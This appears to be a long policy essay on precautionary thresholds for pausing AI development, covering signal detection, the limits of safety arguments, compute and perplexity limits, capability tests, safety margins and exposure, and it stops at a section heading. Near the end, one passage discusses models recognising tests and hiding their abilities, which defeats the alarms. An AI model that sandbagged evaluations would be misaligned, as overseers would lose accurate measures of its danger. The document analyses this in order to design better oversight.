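*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions in the central cases. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation together match them better, and that it makes little sense to rank such practices from weak to strong. A separate problem is that Gardiner's first condition requires that nobody know the probabilities, while his fourth excludes unrealistic outcomes, and calling an outcome unrealistic more or less means that its probability is very low. His principle therefore applies only when people know enough to rule out far-fetched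 outcomes but too little to estimate the probabilities of the rest. People are often in that position, but the line between far-fetched and realistic outcomes will be hard to draw in just the cases where they disagree.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two reasons for giving the worst case extra weight. One is dislike of unknown probabilities, and the other is the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known exactly. These reasons can lead to different decisions. Suppose researchers establish beyond doubt that the disaster in the earlier example has a 1% chance. Someone who was cautious because the probability was unknown would now carry on, since 1% is below the break-even level, but someone with the second reason might still pause. The paper argues that the second reason is the better foundation for the precautionary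 principle, and it shows how either can support a milder rule that gives the worst case more weight than other outcomes, but not all the weight.

### False alarms, misses and the quality of the test

So far the probability has been given, as a number or a range. In practice, a regulator or company runs tests and has to decide how bad a result must be before it stops work. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, treats this as a problem in signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for telling a real signal from noise.

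A test might give each system a danger score, with harmless systems averaging 0 and dangerous ones averaging higher. Scores vary within each group, so the two groups overlap. The gap between the two averages, divided by the spread of the scores, is the test's *discriminability*, or *d′*. When *d′* is 0, the test does no better than chance. When it is 1, a randomly chosen dangerous system outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 76% of the time, and when it is 2, this rises to 92%.

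The regulator picks a cut-off score, *x*, and pauses every system that scores above it. A lower cut-off means more false alarms and fewer misses. If the scores follow bell curves with a spread of 1, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is:

*x* = *d′*/2 + ln(*β*)/*d′*

where *β* = (chance that the system is harmless / chance that it is dangerous) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

When the considerations balance, *β* is 1 and the cut-off is halfway between the two averages. The more harm a miss does, the smaller *β* is and the lower the cut-off.

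Suppose that 1% of systems are dangerous and that a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. Then *β* is 99 × 1/1,000, or 0.099, and its natural logarithm is about −2.31. The results for tests of different quality are as follows, with costs measured so that one false alarm costs 1:

| *d′* | Best cut-off | Harmless systems paused | Dangerous systems missed | Average cost of errors per system |
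|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no useful test) | Pause everything | 100% | 0% | 0.99 |
| 1 | −1.81 | 96.5% | 0.2% | 0.98 |
| 2 | −0.16 | 56% | 1.6% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% | 0.35 |

With the weak test, the regulator pauses nearly every system, so testing makes little difference. When a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even rule is to pause any system whose probability of being harmful is above about 0.1%. Before testing, that probability is 1% for every system, ten times the threshold, so the test can change the decision only by clearing a system. At *d′* = 1, only about one harmless system in 29 scores low enough to be cleared.

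A regulator could also try to reduce false alarms by arguing for a higher level. Suppose everybody accepts that a miss is only 79 times as bad as a false alarm. With the weak test, the share of harmless systems paused then drops from 96.5% to 23%, the same as with the strong test. But the weak test now misses 39% of dangerous systems, whereas the strong test misses 1.2%. Moving the level reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better test can reduce the total. Money spent arguing over small changes to the level would often do more good if spent on testing.

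Researchers conventionally set their tests to raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. Kaivanto notes that this figure is a habit that ignores the consequences of errors, and he suggests that the precautionary principle exists partly to correct for this. In the example, a regulator who used the 5% convention with the weak test would miss 74% of the dangerous systems. Losses from errors would be about 7.5 per system, nearly eight times the loss from pausing everything.

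#### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto mainly asks when a regulator should act without waiting for better evidence. He compares the precautionary principle with the "innovation principle", which industry groups have promoted in the European Union as a counterweight, and argues that the weak forms of both can be derived from the same model. When misses do enough harm relative to false alarms, the best cut-off is so low that practically any test result would lead to a pause, so the regulator should show a red light at once. When false alarms do enough harm relative to misses, practically no result would lead to a pause, and the light should be green. In between, the decision depends on what the tests find, and he recommends an amber light, meaning wait and monitor.

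A stronger test widens the amber range. Suppose the regulator shows red or green only if there is at most a 1% chance of a result that would have changed its decision. With a very weak test (*d′* = 0.2), amber covers values of *β* from about 0.6 to 1.6. With a weak test (*d′* = 1), it covers about 0.06 to 17. The example's value of 0.099 therefore gets a red light with the first test and an amber light with the second.

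As *d′* falls towards zero, amber disappears and even a slight imbalance in the costs of error determines the decision. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarisation. People who have stopped trusting scientists treat every test as worthless, so no experiment will change their minds. Those who fear AI more than they value it want to shut it down, while those who value it more than they fear it want no restrictions.

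"Wait and monitor" is hard to follow because it leaves open whether the system should run in the meantime. Kaivanto proposes a regulatory sandbox, a trial that limits how many people use a product and for how long. These limits keep the losses from a missed hazard low enough for amber to make sense. He doubts that sandboxes suit general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their uses, and without that list nobody can add up the losses from a wrong decision. He also concedes that people with opposing interests will dispute every number in the model.

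The costs of a pause or restriction must include any damage it does, which makes it harder to justify. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, some of the replacements proved toxic to laboratory animals, and many were more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries.

*d′* is hard to measure for speculative hazards, because testers need known dangerous systems to run the test on, and a speculative hazard by definition has no recorded victims. Researchers can plant a fault in an AI system and see whether the test finds it, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed by itself. People can therefore easily overestimate *d′*, the figure that matters most in the model.

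### How small a risk a safety argument can establish

A developer might hope to avoid all this with a proof that the risk is negligible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a proof has limits. When an expert report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. The overall chance is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

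A report might put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and a more precise calculation in the report would not reduce this added risk.

An argument can't support a risk estimate smaller than the chance that the argument is wrong multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. People sometimes leave out the second factor, which makes the claim too strong, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

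One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. People also make serious errors when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

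Their main example is the worry that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State would create "strange matter" that converted everything it touched. A safety analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the Moon or stars. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

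Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Their corrected analysis still supported the conclusion and put the risk even lower, at under one in a trillion per year.

The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments for the safety of the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. They argued first that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If some were stable, cosmic rays would make them too. The collider's black holes could be dangerous while the natural ones were harmless only if black holes quickly shed their electric charge, which known physics suggests they can't do. Finally, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that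 astronomers can still see. A catastrophe would require all these arguments to fail. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of a flaw in the arguments were only one in 10,000, the overall risk could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁶, and nobody knows anything about their own mistakes that precisely.

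Ord and colleagues also ask what would make the CERN collider acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive and a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety argument, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They say that nobody had argued for so low a figure. This criticism seems a little harsh, since most mistakes in a calculation about black holes would not cause any to form, but they are right that the figure needs its own argument.

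Doubt about the argument behind a one-in-a-billion estimate can raise the estimate much more than lower it, because there is hardly any room below it. This reasoning does not forbid trivial acts such as dropping a pencil. The fear that dropping it might end the world is a bare possibility, and the opposite fear, that not dropping it might, cancels it out.

For AI, whether the correction changes the decision depends on the threshold. Suppose a developer's safety case puts the risk of disaster from a new model at one in 100,000. Reviewers think the case has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and that a flaw would mean a 10% chance of disaster. The risk is then about 0.5%, which is 500 times the developer's figure but still below a 2% threshold. If the possible loss were ten times as large, the threshold would be 0.2%, and the same safety case would fail.

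A second, independent argument as good as the first would cut the chance that both are flawed to 0.25% and the risk to about 0.03%. Two sets of tests are not independent if both assume that a model behaves the same way when it is being watched, because both would fail if that assumption were false.

### How much risk economic growth could justify

The remaining question is how large *C* and *L* are when the disaster is human extinction and the cost of caution is the wealth that AI might have created. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works this out with standard economic models. In the main one, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. Society must accept the technology or do without it for good. Jones calculates the highest extinction risk at which accepting it is still better:

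| How quickly extra income loses its value | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*γ* ≈ 1) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The parameter *γ* measures how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. At *γ* = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so a large enough boom can make up for almost any risk. At *γ* = 2, well-being has a ceiling. Jones sets the value of a year of life in the United States at six times a year's consumption, which puts an average American at 6 on a scale with a maximum of 7. Even infinite wealth could only move that person from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway, so the extra gain from a boom justifies only a small risk of losing the 6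 they already have.

The value of longer life has no such ceiling. If AI cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years. With Jones's discounting of the future, that would raise the value of a life by a third, which is enough on its own to justify a 25% risk of extinction. People who would die of cancer without AI may reasonably accept some chance of dying from AI.

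The high cut-offs in the last column therefore depend on a very optimistic medical forecast and on there being no safer way to get the cures. If slower or narrower AI research could halve the death rate without the extinction risk, people would have no reason to accept that risk for the same benefit.

Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Without medical gains, less discounting lowers it because more is at stake. For infinite income at *γ* = 2, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. With medical gains, the same change raises it from about 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. A result that can shift from 3% to 91% depending on whether medical gains are included is a poor basis for choosing a threshold, and Jones says the models are meant to show what the answer depends on.

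He also notes that they treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is much worse. He adds that they leave out safety research and the option of delaying AI until it is less dangerous.

That last omission matters most for pauses. Jones's cut-offs are break-even probabilities for giving up AI permanently, which means losing all its benefits and removing all its risk. A pause gives up fewer benefits and removes less risk. If the loss from a pause is a twentieth of the loss from a permanent ban, and the pause removes a tenth of the risk, then at *γ* = 2 the cut-off falls by half, from 4.9% to roughly 2.5%.

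*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. For somebody with *γ* = 2, a 5% risk is slightly too high if AI brings only economic growth, but easily acceptable if AI also doubles the human lifespan. Two people who agree on the risk could therefore disagree about whether to accept it because one expects AI to improve medicine more than the other does.

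In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will go ahead and estimates how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, this valuation justifies spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. In most of the exceptions, the risk of extinction is low and the available measures do little to reduce it.

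## Thresholds based on nearness to a dangerous capability

The break-even formula requires a probability of disaster, which nobody can measure directly from an AI model. Developers and governments therefore measure something easier and use it to judge how close a model is to being dangerous.

Such a rule starts from a *threat model*, which describes how harm could happen and what an AI system would have to be able to do to cause it. Suppose a gang with no expert hackers wants to black out a city. The dangerous capability might be breaking into a power company's control network without expert help. Testers then estimate how far a model is from having it. They could build ten practice networks of increasing difficulty, from a badly configured home router to a copy of the power company's system, and see how many the model can break into. If breaking into the tenth shows the dangerous capability,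 the rule might take effect at the sixth, which leaves the developer time to add safeguards before any model can break into the tenth.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls the alarm level a "yellow line" and the dangerous level a "red line". Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, and models above it need much stronger evidence of safety. A model crosses the red line when its capability gets too far ahead of the work on its safety, so a careful developer could reach a higher capability than a careless one before crossing it. This definition fits Amodei's view that the hazard depends on the developer, but it is hard to turn into a rule because nobody has a unit for comparing a gain in safety with a gain in capability.

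Most rules in use or under discussion are based on one of four things: the computing power used to train a model, how well it predicts text, what it can do in tests, or the risk itself. Each is closer to the harm than the one before it, and usually harder to measure.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but doesn't have to pause development or release. An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

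Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would use compute thresholds to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide whether a developer may go ahead. Compute is easy to measure and known early, but it is a very imperfect guide to risk.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, propose a "pause button" that would stop any training run above a set amount of compute. They argue mainly that tests for dangerous capabilities find only the dangers somebody thought to test for, whereas a compute limit also guards against dangers nobody has imagined. A limit can also take effect before the model exists. They mention regulatory proposals to limit computing clusters to 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would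 reach the EU's threshold in about 28 hours, so waiting for the finished model would not delay a regulator long.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the proposed limit, and people used the model worldwide in 2025 without a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. They set the limit low because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low, which is the worst-case reasoning described in the previous section. Someone who doesn't share their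 view of the stakes has little reason to prefer a limit of 10²⁴ to one of 10²⁶.

A fixed compute limit also weakens over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the limit was set. To address this, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than before. The European Commission can already update the EU's figure without a full vote in Parliament. Regular updates would help, but a limit based on test scores shares some of the tests' faults, so Al Ramiah and colleagues ask for a substantial safety margin.

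### Predictive loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models, and eventually limit them, by how well they predict text. This measure takes better algorithms into account.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of data. Developers then check its predictions on data they held back:

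loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss (also called log-perplexity) is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, the same uncertainty as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises what the company saw as the loss fell. The middle column is a conversion that assumes natural logarithms and uses the geometric mean:

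| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown; Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

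A ten-point gain in predicting the next token seems to account for most of the difference between a chatbot and a system that settles open mathematical questions. But Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance that these abilities would appear where they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who says more bluntly that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

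A perplexity threshold therefore does not need a threat model. Crossing it can indicate that something new is likely to appear soon, but not whether that will be a mathematical proof or a way to shut down a power grid. The lack of a threat model helps against dangers nobody has imagined, but it also makes the threshold harder to justify to a developer who has to stop, because the only evidence is a trend and a series of past surprises.

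Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* (The Straits Times) reports that he specified neither the first limit nor when it might take effect. The window from 0.68 to 0.70, which some readers took for the limit, is an extrapolation and not the ceiling he wants the industry to adopt (Exame, 2026). His proposal therefore has a quantity to measure, a restriction and a rough condition for lifting it, but like the thresholds Amodei wants in law, it lacks a level and a margin.

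#### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki lists four problems with perplexity as a shared measure, which Mint's *Explained* quotes in full.

First, developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that they also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. A model that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens scores 0.92 per token, while one that splits it into 1,700 scores 0.71 and seems to be on the edge of Pachocki's window. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a per-token limit without a correction would hit Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that nobody had proposed a specific rule and that the correction was easy. It is easy, since one can divide by the number of characters instead, but the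 difference in data remains. OpenAI measured its loss on a fixed sample of its own internal code, which other companies don't have. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no figures from other developers are available.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it misses everything that happens after pretraining. The latter is a more serious problem for a limit, because teaching a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its loss. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the later model could do far more. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

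In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined how 19 downloadable reasoning models' scores on a broad index of capabilities depended on release date and loss, which he measured in a way that doesn't depend on tokens. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall, or 52% as fast (plausible range 35% to 75%). If this held everywhere, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it holds for the most advanced companies. Under a cap, they would also move money and researchers from pretraining to later stages, so progress may slow by less than half.

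The fourth problem is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. It can't be zero, because text is never fully predictable. As models approach that minimum, a small fall in loss could mean a large gain in ability, so a margin of 0.05 that was ample at a loss of 0.90 might be far too small at 0.70.

Developers could also cheat by making a capable model score badly on perplexity. Ivanov's example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be arbitrarily capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do appear. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, expects that a company could raise its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

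Toby Ord, one of the philosophers behind *Probing the Improbable*, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI took the measurements, partly because recent models get more training on code. Ivanov got similar results with code and ordinary web pages, which is reassuring about code in general but not about OpenAI's small private sample.

Even with these faults, perplexity is probably a better trigger than compute. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued for it in a personal capacity on the grounds that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which shows up in the loss but not in a count of operations. The main obstacle, which Pachocki put first, is that companies can't share a limit until a second company publishes comparable figures.

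### Capability tests and risk estimates

Testing what a model can do is a more direct way to gauge its danger than measuring its compute or loss. Koessler and colleagues recommend capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safeguards, including a pause. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all written such thresholds into their policies, mainly for weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to act without supervision.

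The risk from a model depends on its capabilities, but also on who can access it, how many of those people want to misuse it, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies mostly consider whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is, which can make their thresholds too strict.

Other industries set limits on the risk itself. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators call a plant's risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

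A capability threshold for AI could be calculated from a risk limit. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of success, so the chance of an attack is about 2%. A government decides that AI may add at most one percentage point. If all 20 groups can use a model, it must raise each group's chance by no more than 0.05 percentage points, to 0.15%. The capability threshold is therefore the level of help that raises a group's chance of success by half. If safeguards keep ten groups from using the model, the other ten could each double their chance before the total reached the limit.

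This approach lets the government hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. It also requires the government to say how much risk it accepts before a company asks permission for a particular model. But every number in the example is invented, and real estimates would not be much more reliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

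### How wide the margin should be

A warning has to come early enough for people to respond. People can work out how early using METR's measure of a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Suppose a threat model concludes that the danger begins at 40-hour tasks. Horizons double every four months, it takes six months to get from a test result to working safeguards, and tests understate what models can do by a factor of 1.5, perhaps because the testers are less persistent than a criminal would be. In six months the best models improve by a factor of 2^(6/4), or 2.83. To be in time, the response must start when true ability is at 40 / 2.83, or 14.1 hours. At that point the test reads only 14.1 / 1.5, or 9.4 hours, so that is where the rule must fire:

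alarm level = dangerous level / (understatement × 2^(response time / doubling time))

The result is sensitive to each of the guesses that go into it:

| Assumption changed | Alarm level |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4 hours |
| Horizons double every seven months | 14.7 hours |
| Horizons double every three months | 6.7 hours |
| Safeguards take a year | 3.3 hours |
| Tests understate ability by a factor of 3 | 4.7 hours |
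| Tests take place only every three months | 5.6 hours |

The last row allows for a model that passes the alarm level the day after a test, which adds three months to the response time. The two rows on doubling times cover roughly the range of METR's estimates, from about seven months for the period since 2019 to 89 days for models since 2024. The long-run trend gives an alarm level more than twice as high as the recent trend does.

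Past trends may also be a poor guide. Pachocki thinks AI could help find fundamental improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and OpenAI's loss was already falling much faster in 2026 than before. If the doubling time shrank to two months just as the six-month response began, models would improve eightfold during the response, and the alarm would need to have gone off at 3.3 hours.

A 50% success rate is also an arbitrary cutoff. An attacker who needs to succeed only once can keep trying, and three independent attempts at 50% give an 88% chance of at least one success. For such a hazard, the dangerous level should be defined by a much lower success rate, which models reach on longer tasks.

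Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, included a safety margin measured in compute, adjusted for better algorithms. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in this measure and to set the alarm threshold a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model just under the threshold at one test could therefore grow at most fourfold before the next, which would leave it a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

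### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

In practice, companies have often raised the alarm because they could no longer show that a model was below the dangerous level, without having found that it had reached that level.

If a model can't answer textbook questions about viruses, it can hardly guide someone through making one, so failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is safe. Passing is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous, because a lot of laboratory work isn't in textbooks. As models improve, they pass the easy tests first. For a period after that, the tests no longer show that a model is safe, but nothing yet shows that it is dangerous.

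Anthropic reached that point on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3). The ASL-3 safeguards were for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had that ability, but could not clearly rule it out as it had for earlier models. It added filters that block a narrow range of questions and answers about such weapons, and tightened security against theft of the model.

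OpenAI did much the same on 17 July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still released the product, with training to refuse dangerous requests, automated monitors and penalties for users who tried to get around them.

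The best later evidence doesn't settle whether these were false alarms. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those for rebuilding a virus. Some could use AI models of the time, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, but the difference was not significant. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and the 50% increase that exceeded the limit in the earlier example.

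Acting was still reasonable in both cases. The precautions mainly cost money and annoyed some biologists with legitimate questions, so even a very low probability of harm was enough to justify them.

The third case was more disruptive. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The company's 2025 framework defined this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, and the two-week halt in reinforcement learning happened the same month. This time OpenAI judged that its suspicion was correct, and it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. Two days later it began a limited release that reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The evidence had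 also been stronger from the start, because of the Hugging Face break-in.

When these companies said they "cannot rule out" the danger, they had more than the bare possibility that makes precaution absurd. They had described the danger in advance, and the models had passed tests that their predecessors had failed. But the rule may never switch off. A model is cleared by failing a test of dangerous capability, so once models pass every such test, developers can't rule out the danger for any later model either. Permanent filters on questions about nerve gas are tolerable, but a permanent halt in training is a much larger step that would need positive evidence of danger or a realistic plan for better tests.

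### Where the measurements fail

METR's time horizons show how quickly models can exceed what a test can measure. METR estimated a horizon of about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the 9.4-hour alarm in the example would already have gone off. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If the test understates ability by a factor of 1.5, a reading of 16 hours corresponds to 24. At a doubling every four months, a model would go from 24 hours to 40 in about three more months, and nobody could reliably measure its progress in that range. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to write them, and skilled people have to spend a week or more on each to establish how long it takes.

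A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase, and expects the main methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse. The margin could then no longer assume that tests understate ability by a steady factor of 1.5. If a model hid most of its ability and the true factor were 5, the alarm would have to go off at 2.8 hours, and a model that hid all of it would never set off the alarm. Compute and loss are better here because a model can't alter the number of operations that went into training it, and developers calculate the loss directly from its predictions, usually before anyone has trained it to act on its own. This is a good reason to keep a crude measure alongside the capability tests, even if the tests are usually more informative.

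The margin calculation assumes that ability grows smoothly, but models arrive one at a time. Suppose the latest model's measured horizon is nine hours, just under the alarm level, and its successor is three times as good. The successor's true horizon is 9 × 1.5 × 3, or 40.5 hours, so the first warning comes from a model that is already past the dangerous level. OpenAI's experience with mathematics was somewhat like this. It had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and after an upgrade to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another. Testing a model several times during training catches some of these jumps, but it would miss one that comes from a new way of using a finished model.

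People can also change the rule as a model nears the threshold. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic put a new version of its policy into effect, which no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company may have had good reasons both times, since a safeguard can turn out to be impractical and a pause may achieve little if a rival carries on. But Anthropic could have considered these reasons when it wrote the original rules, and it acted on them when the rules were about to become burdensome.

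Some changes to a threshold are justified, since a compute limit becomes useless if nobody ever lowers it. A change is easier to trust if the conditions for it, such as a set improvement in efficiency, were written into the rule beforehand, and if someone other than the developer decides. Koessler and colleagues favour fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know how large it is. But they acknowledge that this shifts some of the pressure to understate risk onto the estimates. A company that can't raise the alarm level can still choose a test less likely to reveal the capability, stop looking for it sooner, or report the lower of two results.

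## Thresholds based on how many people and systems are exposed

Capability tests are useful only if testers can tell how dangerous a model is. When they can't, a rule can still limit how much the model could damage. Suppose a company wants to put an untested AI controller in people's heating systems. Nobody knows how likely it is to fail, but the chance can't exceed 100%. If only 50 houses have one, then at worst 50 houses go cold:

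greatest possible harm = number exposed × severity for each

An exposure-based threshold limits how many people and systems are exposed. For example, a company might need a safety review before it installs a 51st controller, regardless of what anyone believes about the first 50.

This ceiling holds only if the harm stays where the product is. If the controllers can also send commands to the local power grid, 50 of them could put a whole town at risk. A chatbot with a single user could contribute to millions of deaths if that user is making a biological weapon. The count therefore has to include everyone the harm could reach, which is much harder to establish than the number of customers.

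### The parts of exposure

For an AI system, exposure has at least six parts that somebody could measure:

| Part | What to measure | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How many people have access, and who they are | One skilled attacker can matter more than a million people asking for recipes |
| Tool access | Whether the system can run code, send email or spend money | One tool may open the way to others |
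| Autonomy | How many steps it takes without a person's approval | The person may approve everything unread |
| Connected systems | Which computers it can reach, directly or through another | Connections that nobody has written down |
| Duration | Hours of operation, multiplied by the number of copies | A thousand copies running for an hour do as much as one running for six weeks |
| Reversibility | Whether the developer can withdraw the system, and how fast | Damage done before the withdrawal |

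Reversibility affects how to read the other five. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every user within minutes. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, everyone who has downloaded them keeps a working copy. The relevant figure for a model like that is how many people might ever get it, rather than how many use it today.

There is no agreed way to combine the six parts into one number. Regulators of chemicals and air travel have a simpler job because they can measure exposure in grams and have had much longer to work on the problem.

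### Banning by hazard or allowing by dose

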